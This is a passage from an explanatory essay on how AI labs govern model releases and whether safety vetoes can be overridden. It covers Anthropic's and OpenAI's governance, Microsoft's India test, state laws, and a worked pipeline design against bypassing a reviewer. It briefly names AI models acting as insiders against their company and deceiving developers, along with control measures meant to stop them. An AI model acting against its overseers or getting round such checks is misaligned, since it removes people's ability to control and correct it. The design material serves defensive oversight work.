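2. The employee confirms the request on a hardware security device.
3. Another employee approves it.
4. The system grants only the permissions the job needs.

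By May 2025, Anthropic was using two-party authorisation for access to model weights. Its *Activating ASL3 Protections* lists this among more than 100 security controls. (ASL-3, or AI Safety Level 3, is the company's name for a set of safeguards.) The rule makes it harder for one employee, or a thief with one employee's account, to take the weights. It gives the approver a veto only if the employee cannot ask somebody else after a refusal.

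The programs that generate responses for customers also need constant access to the model weights, so an employee who could alter one of these programs could reach the weights without asking for access. Anthropic's plan therefore combined approvals with mandatory code review, and the company allows only approved software to run on employees' computers.

In its 2025 report on these safeguards, Anthropic also lists a limit on how fast data can leave its systems. If a model's weights took up a terabyte and the limit were one megabyte a second, copying them out would take nearly 12 days. Like a spending limit on a cryptocurrency wallet, the limit gives people time to notice a theft even if the thief has deceived both approvers.

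About a week before it activated these protections, Anthropic excluded all sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security must stop. It had previously excluded only those working for a state. According to the current version of its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the main danger at that level was that many people would misuse a model, and this was more likely to result from a trick that defeats the safeguards than from theft. Few employees were capable of stealing the weights anyway. Anthropic may be right about the size of the risk, but those few employees are the ones a two-person rule most needs to restrain.

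In the same document, Anthropic recommends much stricter controls for any company whose AI dramatically speeds up AI research. These controls should stop even malicious insiders, "up to and including the company's CEO", from getting round the company's rules on using its models. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic told investors on 10 November 2026 that it had reached this threshold, judging by the models it expected to build. But the stricter controls are an industry-wide recommendation, and Anthropic does not promise to meet them unilaterally.

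A company's model may also act as an insider, since companies now use their models to write code and run experiments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) treats weight security, code review and isolated test environments as ways to block a model that acts against the company's wishes.

### Who decides on a release

The three companies below each publish a safety framework covering the dangerous abilities they test for and who decides what to do about them.

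| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who recommends | Internal experts, who draft a Risk Report | Safety Advisory Group, made up of staff | Staff who write the safety case for the model |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive, or someone they choose | An internal Google council |
| Who else can block | The board; sometimes the Long-Term Benefit Trust | The board and its safety committee | Google's senior management |
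| Who can amend the framework | The board, after consulting the trust | Chief executive, subject to the board | Google |
| Who must learn of an override | Board and trust, after the decision; the public, through later reports | The board's safety committee can demand reports | No general duty; aims to tell governments about serious unmitigated risks |

At OpenAI, the chief executive appoints the advisory group and can release a model against its advice, just as an American president can order a nuclear launch against the advice of every official present. The board can reverse the chief executive's decision. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the board's safety committee could halt a release even if the framework allowed it. The committee can use this veto only if it hears about the release in time.

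Anthropic requires two people at the top to approve a model release. One is the Responsible Scaling Officer, whose refusal should be enough to stop it. But the policy doesn't prohibit replacing an officer who refuses. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of the company, took the post in October 2024. A co-founder is harder to push aside than an ordinary employee, but probably shares more of the chief executive's outlook and financial interests.

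Anthropic's board and its trust, an outside body described below, normally receive the Risk Report after the two executives have approved it. But if the case for going ahead depends heavily on a comparison with rivals, for example that the model adds little to the danger their models already pose, the board and the trust must both approve the report, so either can refuse. The policy does not assign the decision about whether the comparison plays a "major role" to anyone independent of the executives. Executives who wanted to avoid the extra approvals could try to make their case without the comparison.

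The approvals apply to the reports Anthropic publishes every three to six months, not to each release. If the company releases a much more capable model between reports, it must publish an analysis of the risks, but the policy does not require the board or the trust to approve that analysis first.

Outside reviewers have even less power to delay a release. They receive the Risk Report up to a week after the board and trust do, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. The trust can demand an outside review at any time. Otherwise, a review is mandatory only if the published report leaves out important information and covers a model that has crossed the research threshold. Anthropic's statement to investors may not have made a review mandatory, because the company had judged a day earlier that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not itself crossed the threshold.

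Companies can also change the framework. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts. A board member wrote that the company preferred flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic did this openly and published its reasons, so it was not a quiet override. But an employee who had relied on the pledge to refuse a release would have immediately lost that basis for refusing, since a new version can take effect on the day the company publishes it.

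### Microsoft's test in India

OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review major uses of OpenAI's models before launch. In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had recently left OpenAI, told The New York Times that in 2022 Microsoft had tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. He said this version used GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released.

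Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used GPT-4. It later confirmed that small tests in India had included an early version of the model and that the safety board had not reviewed them beforehand.

Kokotajlo believed that the safety board did nothing to stop the wider launch after it learned of the tests, but Microsoft maintained that a forerunner of the board had reviewed and approved the wider launch in early 2023. Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, later wrote that one of OpenAI's directors heard about the India test from an employee, just after a long board meeting at which Sam Altman, the chief executive, had not mentioned it.

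If these accounts are right, the test was a quiet override, and an easy one because Microsoft already had the model and the servers to run it. The companies had agreed to require the joint board's approval, but no technical step depended on it. Google's Borg, by contrast, withholds the credentials a program needs until the program passes a check. OpenAI might have done something similar by giving Microsoft a model that would run only with a key from the safety board, though Microsoft would then have depended on OpenAI's goodwill to run its own product.

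No evidence has emerged that the test hurt anyone. But it showed that when a company shares a model's weights, the recipient can release the model too, whatever the contract requires.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four days later he was set to return. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) attributes his return to a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors.

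OpenAI's board had six members, so removing Altman required four votes, and three refusals would have blocked it. Altman and his ally Greg Brockman held only two seats, and the other four directors all voted for removal. Nobody has shown that they lacked the legal power to remove him. OpenAI was then a charity that controlled a business, and its investors could not elect or dismiss directors.

They could make the decision very hard to sustain, though. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any employee who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept unless the board resigned. Many of them also stood to make money from a planned share sale that valued the company at about $86 billion and might have collapsed without Altman. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the four directors who had voted against Altman, signed too. If the remaining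 directors had held out, they might have kept control of a company with almost no staff. Three of the four who had dismissed Altman left the board.

Accounts differ on what the directors knew. Helen Toner, one of the three who left, said in 2024 that Altman had repeatedly withheld information from the board and misinformed it about the company's safety processes. A law firm that reviewed the affair for the new board found a breakdown in trust, and concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It also found that the decision did not arise from concerns about the safety of OpenAI's products or the pace of its work. Toner's account and the review are hard to reconcile fully, and OpenAI published only a summary of the review.

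In 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive but could not make the dismissal last a week. A board needs to be able to dismiss a chief executive who releases a model against its decision. The directors gave almost no public explanation, so employees had little reason to take their side. Delaying a model is easier than replacing a chief executive, and staff might have tolerated a board that held back one release for a month.

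### Anthropic's trust and the founders' share

Anthropic has tried to give an outside body more durable power over the company. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust has five seats for trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that four were filled in October 2026, one of them by Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the company sold shares to the public, divides the votes among five classes of share.

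| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on |
|---|---|---|
| T (one share) | The trust | Electing and removing a majority of directors |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the other directors |
| A | Public investors, founders and others | The remaining 49.9% |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few limited matters |
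| N | Mainly partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires it |

The seven founders together hold 50.1% of the vote, so any four who agree can decide a general shareholder vote. If no majority of the founders agrees, their 50.1% is split the same way as the Class A votes. The founders' 50.1% lapses once fewer than three of them have remained in the company for 90 days.

The trust cannot order Anthropic to hold back a model. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. To stop a release the executives wanted, the trustees would have to hear about it, then persuade or replace the directors, who would have to overrule the chief executive. This might take weeks, but a company can release a model in a day. The trust can refuse directly only when the executives justify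 the release by a comparison with rivals, and the board need only consult the trust before amending that rule.

Vacancies weaken the trust further. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes the board in early October, before the share sale. The trust could elect four of the seven directors, but one of those seats was empty, so its directors held only three of the six filled seats. Because the chief executive could break a tie, the trust's directors could all vote to stop a release and still lose.

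Other people can also change the trust's powers. Under Mowshowitz's (2026) interpretation in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the founders can overrule the trust if the employees vote with them. That would take at least four founders and enough employees to carry the staff vote. Before the sale, according to loops, the company's charter gave other shareholders no way to change the trust's powers without its consent. The trust's own agreement, which is not public, probably gave them one. In 2023 Anthropic described a failsafe that let a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust over the trustees' objection.

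The employees' vote is a real obstacle, and a listed company could hardly hide such a change. But employees may not side with the trustees. At OpenAI, about nine in ten employees backed the chief executive against the board.

### The case for leaving the decision with executives

Anthropic's main argument is that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic conceded in its policy that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Semafor reported that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make one-sided commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

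Anthropic still makes some narrower promises. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead in building a model that has crossed the research threshold, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risks. It also promises to match its rivals' safety measures if all of them can make such an argument. But Anthropic itself judges whether either condition holds, and it admits that it will often lack the information to tell.

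Executives also know more than an outside body and can act faster. Some releases fix a dangerous fault in an older model, so a veto that delays every release would sometimes prolong the danger. Detailed rules can also go out of date. Anthropic found that its early policy forced staff to run frequent tests when they could have been improving the tests.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that a leading company can pull others towards safer practices because job candidates and customers reward those practices. He writes that Anthropic has at times given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. On 30 November 2026 he announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco,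 2026).

The pause is good evidence that an executive with final authority will sometimes use that authority to stop a release. It does not commit the company to staying paused, and employees may still be able to use new models internally while general release is on hold.

Competition is a reasonable argument for letting a company change its plans, but a weaker one for telling the board and the trust only after the executives have decided. Giving both bodies a few days' notice would add little time to the months it takes to train a model, and the company could keep an emergency override for urgent fixes.

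### What the state laws reveal

Three American states now require the largest AI developers to disclose more to outsiders. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes them publish and follow a safety framework. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so a weaker rule may be in use for up to a month before the public learns of it.

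The law also protects employees whose work concerns catastrophic risks. If they reasonably believe that the company is creating a serious danger of this kind or breaking the law, they can tell the state's attorney general, and the company may not punish them. Large developers must also provide an anonymous way to report concerns internally. Such protection matters because people who leave can have a lot to lose. Kokotajlo refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI when he left and expected to lose his shares as a result, though OpenAI later dropped the threat. Anthropic promises in its policy not to use such agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns.

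Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to California within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. These incidents include deaths or injuries after somebody steals the weights, and some cases where a model deceives its developer. An executive's decision to release a model over a safety officer's objection does not count as an incident, so the company does not have to report it.

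New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also requires published frameworks but shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours, according to the trade publication The Paypers. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned releases that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor then negotiated a law much closer to California's.

Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. An auditor who can see internal records may find a refusal that executives ignored, even if nobody at the company reports it. But if an override happens soon after one audit, the next auditor may not see it for almost a year. Amodei says evaluators with access like an employee's have begun work at Anthropic, and they could notice an override much sooner.

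None of the three laws lets a regulator, an auditor or a whistleblower veto a release. California can fine a company up to $1 million for a violation, which is small compared with the revenue from a leading model. The European Union's AI Act comes closer to a veto because the European Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model in Europe, but the developer does not need the Commission's approval to release it.

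If these state laws had applied to Microsoft's test in 2022, an employee working on catastrophic risk might have been able to report it with legal protection, and an auditor might have found it the following year. Neither Microsoft nor OpenAI would have had to report the test within days unless it had caused an incident, and the users in India would still have been talking to GPT-4.

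## A worked design: a refused model update in a deployment pipeline

A company that wants a safety refusal to hold has to build it into the deployment pipeline, because a written policy cannot stop a deployment program. Suppose a company supplies an AI model to a night-time medical phone line, where it helps nurses decide how soon each caller needs a doctor. Version 7.1 is in use. The company's safety reviewer tests version 7.2 on 200 practice calls from people with signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Version 7.2 answers faster, but she refuses the update because it tells 12 of the callers to wait until morning, compared with 3 for version 7.1.

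Company policy requires her consent for every new model. But three other people and two programs have legitimate access to parts of the pipeline, and any one of them could deploy 7.2.

| Actor | Ordinary job | Route around the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Release engineer | Trains and submits updates | Resubmits the same file as a patch to 7.1, because patches skip safety review |
| Build program | Packages each model with its settings | Puts the 7.2 file into a package the reviewer has already approved |
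| Deployment program | Sends packages to the production servers | Uses its own production password without waiting for approval |
| Repository administrator | Manages the pipeline's code and rules | Deletes the rule that requires the reviewer |
| Identity administrator | Manages staff accounts | Resets the reviewer's password and approves 7.2 in her name |

An intruder, an AI agent or a forgotten setting could make either program do this. Every route needs only one actor, so the smallest group that can override the veto has one member.

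Real pipelines often have similar weaknesses. According to GitHub's *Deployments and environments*, a project can name up to six people or teams to review a deployment, but only one of them has to approve it. A rejection makes that attempt fail, but the engineer can start another and ask a different reviewer. By default, administrators can also bypass the rules, which GitHub introduced as a way to "break glass" (GitHub, 2023). Bypassing them takes a few clicks and a comment (*Reviewing deployments*). A project can turn this option off.

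GitHub can also withhold the production password from a job until a reviewer approves. That would not help the invented company, because its deployment program has its own copy of the password.

### Refusing a model under any name

The company first tries to block the engineer's route by recording the 7.2 file's cryptographic hash, a fingerprint like the ones Bybit's signers approved. The pipeline then rejects any package containing that file, whatever its name. But the engineer can still override the refusal alone by very slightly changing one of the billions of numbers in the model file, which changes the hash completely while the model gives practically the same advice.

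A better design lists the hashes of approved files and blocks everything else, including patches. Any change to an approved file then makes it unapproved. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of security measures, includes such a "deny-all, permit-by-exception" rule and suggests using hashes or digital signatures to check the files. The reviewer should compute the hash on the machine where she ran her tests. If the engineer supplied it, she might approve a file she had never tested.

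The altered model now has to go through review. But if the company later appoints a deputy reviewer, the engineer could wait until the main reviewer is on holiday and submit the model to the deputy as new. To prevent this, the company records each model's lineage: the model it came from, its training data and its training settings. The training system writes and signs this record, much as a build system does with provenance, because an engineer who wrote it could leave out 7.2. The pipeline rejects any model without a record.

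The refusal then also applies to:

- copies of 7.2 with any change, however small
- models that someone makes by training 7.2 further or compressing it
- models that someone trains from the same starting point on the same data, since they would probably have the same fault

The pipeline sends all of these back to the reviewer who refused 7.2, along with her reasons. It should not ban them outright, because the corrected version will probably be one of them.

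Lineage records can still miss a model trained on 7.2's answers. The engineer could have 7.2 answer thousands of practice calls, save the answers as ordinary data and train another model to imitate them. That model could learn the fault without having 7.2 in its recorded lineage. The company therefore attaches the 200 sepsis calls to the refusal and tests every later model on them. It has to hide the calls from the engineer, who could otherwise train a model to handle just those calls.

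### A check on the production servers

So far the deployment program has done the check using the hash that the build program reports. A compromised build program could report the hash of 7.1 while packaging 7.2, and a compromised deployment program could skip the check.

The company therefore installs a small checking program on the production servers. It computes the hash of each file that arrives and starts the model only if the reviewer has signed that hash. The deployment program can still use its password to deliver 7.2, but the servers will not run it.

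Google Cloud offers customers a similar check for container images, which are packages of software. It is called Binary Authorization, like Google's internal system. Google Cloud's *Use breakglass (GKE, Distributed Cloud)* describes how to bypass the check in an emergency by adding one label to a deployment request, which lets a blocked image run. Google logs each use automatically, and its security monitoring can flag these deployments as a potential threat, according to Google Cloud's *Defense Evasion*. But a program that writes deployment requests could presumably add the label itself. If the invented company copied this feature, its deployment program could again override the refusal on its own.

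A check can also "fail open", which means a fault in the check lets deployments through. Google Cloud's *View audit logs for GKE* lists this among the logged events. In the invented company, if the checking program breaks down, the servers keep running 7.1, so the fault blocks the update but the nurses can still use the model.

### Two administrators for every change

The checking program takes its settings from the repository, so the repository administrator can still change whose signature it requires. The company therefore appoints a second repository administrator and requires both to approve any change to the rules or to the checking program. Appointing a second administrator without requiring both approvals would have made matters worse, because either administrator could then have overridden the refusal alone.

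NIST calls this dual authorisation. For system changes, it calls for two qualified people who can each judge whether a change correctly carries out what the organisation approved. It also suggests rotating the duty to make collusion harder. Another NIST control requires two people to authorise moving or deleting audit records. The invented company also adopts this control, so that no single administrator can erase the evidence.

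Governments have begun to recommend such rules more widely. According to AABB's *CISA Urges Stronger Endpoint Security Controls Following Cyberattack on Stryker* (2026), a cyberattack hit the Microsoft systems of Stryker, a medical technology company, on 11 March 2026. A week later CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, advised organisations to require a second administrator's approval for actions such as wiping devices, and for changes to applications, scripts and access roles.

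The identity administrator can still approve 7.2 in the reviewer's name by resetting the reviewer's credentials. To prevent this kind of impersonation in its own approval service, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, began emailing approvers a six-digit code in February 2026, which they must enter before their vote counts (AWS, 2026). The code helps only if the administrator cannot read or redirect the approver's email, and in some companies the same person manages both identity and email accounts.

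The invented company requires two identity administrators for every reset. Google's *Multi-party approval for sensitive actions* describes a similar rule for office accounts: a second top-level administrator must approve changes to account-recovery and two-step login settings. But one top-level administrator can turn the feature off, and Google's instructions mention no second approval for that. If the invented company's rule could be turned off the same way, one person could again override the veto alone.

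AWS protects its rule better because an active approval team must itself approve any change to its members or quorum, according to *Terms and concepts for Multi-party approval*. The invented company copies this by giving its safety staff a say in changes to their own powers.

### Notices and silence

When two administrators propose a change to the rules or to an approver's account, the checking program sends the reviewer and her deputy a message showing the current setting beside the proposed one. The message goes through an outside messaging company to phones that neither the release team nor the administrators manage. The checking program accepts the change only if the reviewer or the deputy approves it within 24 hours, using a signing device whose signature the messaging company cannot forge.

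If the reviewer doesn't answer, the change is refused, whether it is a new model or a change to the rules. AWS also rejects requests that go unanswered for 24 hours, and Google's requests expire after three days. Some cryptocurrency wallets instead let a change take effect after a delay unless someone cancels it. That would be weaker here, because the change would go through if the reviewer missed the message.

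Two administrators now need the deputy's help to override the refusal by changing the rules. The reviewer would still receive the message unless somebody at the messaging company helped them block it.

### Counting the smallest overriding group again

Suppose each actor has a 2% chance per year of turning dishonest or being compromised by an attacker, and that a fifth of these failures have a cause that affects both members of a pair. The beta factor formula then gives about a 0.43% chance per year that both members fail. Suppose also that the deputy would wrongly agree to one bad change in ten. These numbers are invented, so only the comparison between rows is useful.

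| Repairs so far | Who can override alone | Smallest overriding group | Chance per year that some route is open |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Engineer, either program, either administrator | 1 | 9.6% |
| List of refused hashes | The same five | 1 | 9.6% |
| Approval for every file, with lineage | Either program, either administrator | 1 | 7.8% |
| Check on the production servers | Either administrator | 1 | 4.0% |
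| Two people for rule changes | Identity administrator | 1 | 2.4% |
| Two people for account changes | Nobody | 2 | 0.85% |
| Agreement from the reviewer or deputy | Nobody | 3 | 0.08% |

The first four repairs cut the risk by three quarters, but the smallest group that can override the veto still has only one member. The risk reduction is the better measure if failures are random. But an intruder who can choose which account to attack will pick the identity administrator's, and the first four repairs do very little to prevent that.

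If the two identity administrators failed independently, both would fail in 0.04% of years, about a tenth of the figure in the example. But they may share a manager or use the same software.

### An emergency override

On a Saturday night, a database change makes version 7.1 show nurses the wrong patient's allergies. Version 7.0 has the same fault, but 7.2 does not. The reviewer is on a flight. Switching the model off would leave six nurses to sort several hundred calls by hand, so 7.2 might be the least bad choice for a few hours, despite its weakness on sepsis.

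NIST provides for an "audited override" in conditions that the organisation defines beforehand, and gives a threat to human life as one example. The invented company's override works like this:

1. Anyone can request it, but two people outside the release team must approve: the duty doctor and the head of security. They see the reviewer's reasons for refusing.
2. The permission covers only the exact 7.2 file and expires after four hours. The approvers choose what the servers will run afterwards, and an extension needs a new request.
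3. The checking program immediately notifies the reviewer, her deputy and a member of the company's board.
4. Within a week, somebody who neither requested nor approved the override examines whether it was justified and reports to the board.

The duty doctor also tells the nurses to ignore the model's advice about infections until the permission expires.

An approver can make the request himself, so two people are now enough to put 7.2 into use. In the invented figures, the yearly chance that some route is open rises from 0.08% to 0.51%, and most of that comes from the override. The company accepts this because the two approvers would need help from the messaging company to hide the override.

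### Stopping and rolling back

NIST tells organisations to consider the risks of dual authorisation when public safety demands an immediate response. AWS's *What is Multi-party approval?* likewise advises that the service might not suit operations that cannot wait. If a model starts giving dangerous advice, the nurse in charge should not have to find a second person before stopping it. The invented company therefore uses an asymmetric veto, in which the nurse in charge, the reviewer and the engineer on duty can each stop the model alone, but starting a new one takes full approval.

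But stopping the model can also cause harm, as it would have on that Saturday night. The stop control therefore offers three choices: return to an earlier approved version, block the model's advice on one subject, or switch the model off and have the nurses use printed instructions. The nurses need to practise with the printed instructions, or switching the model off will be dangerous too.

Rolling back can also be unsafe, because an attacker might persuade someone to restore an old version in order to exploit its security hole. One person acting alone can therefore roll back only to a version whose approval is still valid, and the reviewer withdraws a version's approval when she learns it has a serious fault.

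People will sometimes stop a good model by mistake, so any two of the three people who can stop an approved version can also restart it. The person who stopped it receives a notice. The two cannot start 7.2 this way, because it was never approved.

### An absent, mistaken or compromised reviewer

If silence counts as refusal, a reviewer on holiday blocks every update. A reviewer who answers within 24 hours nine times in ten would stall one update in ten. Adding an equally reliable deputy would cut that to one in a hundred, though more would stall if both tend to be away at the same time. The deputy can approve new models, but the checking program rejects their signature on 7.2 or anything related to it.

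AWS labels an approver inactive after two or more unanswered requests. According to AWS's *Multi-party approval now supports approval team baselining* (2026), customers can also send a test request to find out who is reachable before they need an answer.

The reviewer might also be wrong about 7.2. If the two versions were equally good, a gap as large as 12 against 3 would appear by chance in up to about 4% of such tests. The engineer can ask her to run 2,000 practice calls instead of 200. If she still refuses, he can appeal to the duty doctor and the head of security. If there is no emergency, they have time to hear both sides, and they must give written reasons. They may overrule her, but she and the board will know.

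A thief who took over the reviewer's account and signing device could approve 7.2 before she had tested it. The repairs so far protect a refusal, and here she would not have made one. The checking program therefore notifies her of every approval in her name and waits an hour before starting the model, which gives her a chance to stop it. The company could also require the deputy to approve every release, but two vetoes would block more good updates than one.

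If staff suspect a theft, one administrator can suspend the reviewer's account. The suspension cannot put 7.2 into use, because a suspended reviewer cannot approve anything and her earlier refusals still stand. Restoring the account requires two administrators and the deputy's agreement, since it might let the thief back in.

### What the published controls leave out

NIST's catalogue contains many of these parts, but organisations do not have to use them all. NIST also publishes three baselines, which are starting sets of controls for systems where a failure would have a low, moderate or high impact. The moderate and high baselines include separation of duties and lists of permitted software, but none of the three includes dual authorisation, audited overrides or signed software components. An organisation could probably apply every control in the high baseline and still let one administrator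 change the rule that protects the reviewer.

The hash and signature controls can confirm that a file is the one somebody approved, but not that two different files contain nearly the same model, so a company has to design its own lineage rules. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* outlines a project to adapt the catalogue to AI, with proposed versions for AI agents and for AI developers. It lists a draft only for the predictive AI version, an annotated outline from January 2026.

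The cloud approval services cover short lists of actions. AWS protects certain operations on backups and payment keys, and Google protects settings for accounts, security and some office tools. Neither list includes deploying a model, so the invented company would have to build that approval step itself or adapt another product.

The quorum may also be too low. AWS allows a team of three with a quorum of two, so no single approver has a veto.

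Other routes bypass the pipeline. Someone with a copy of 7.2 could run it on different servers, much as Microsoft reportedly ran GPT-4 in India without the joint safety board's approval. An operator with full control of the production machines could replace the checking program, unless that access also requires two people. The chief executive could dismiss the reviewer and appoint someone who will approve 7.2. The company can require the duty doctor and the head of security to approve any new reviewer, but the chief executive may be able to replace them too.
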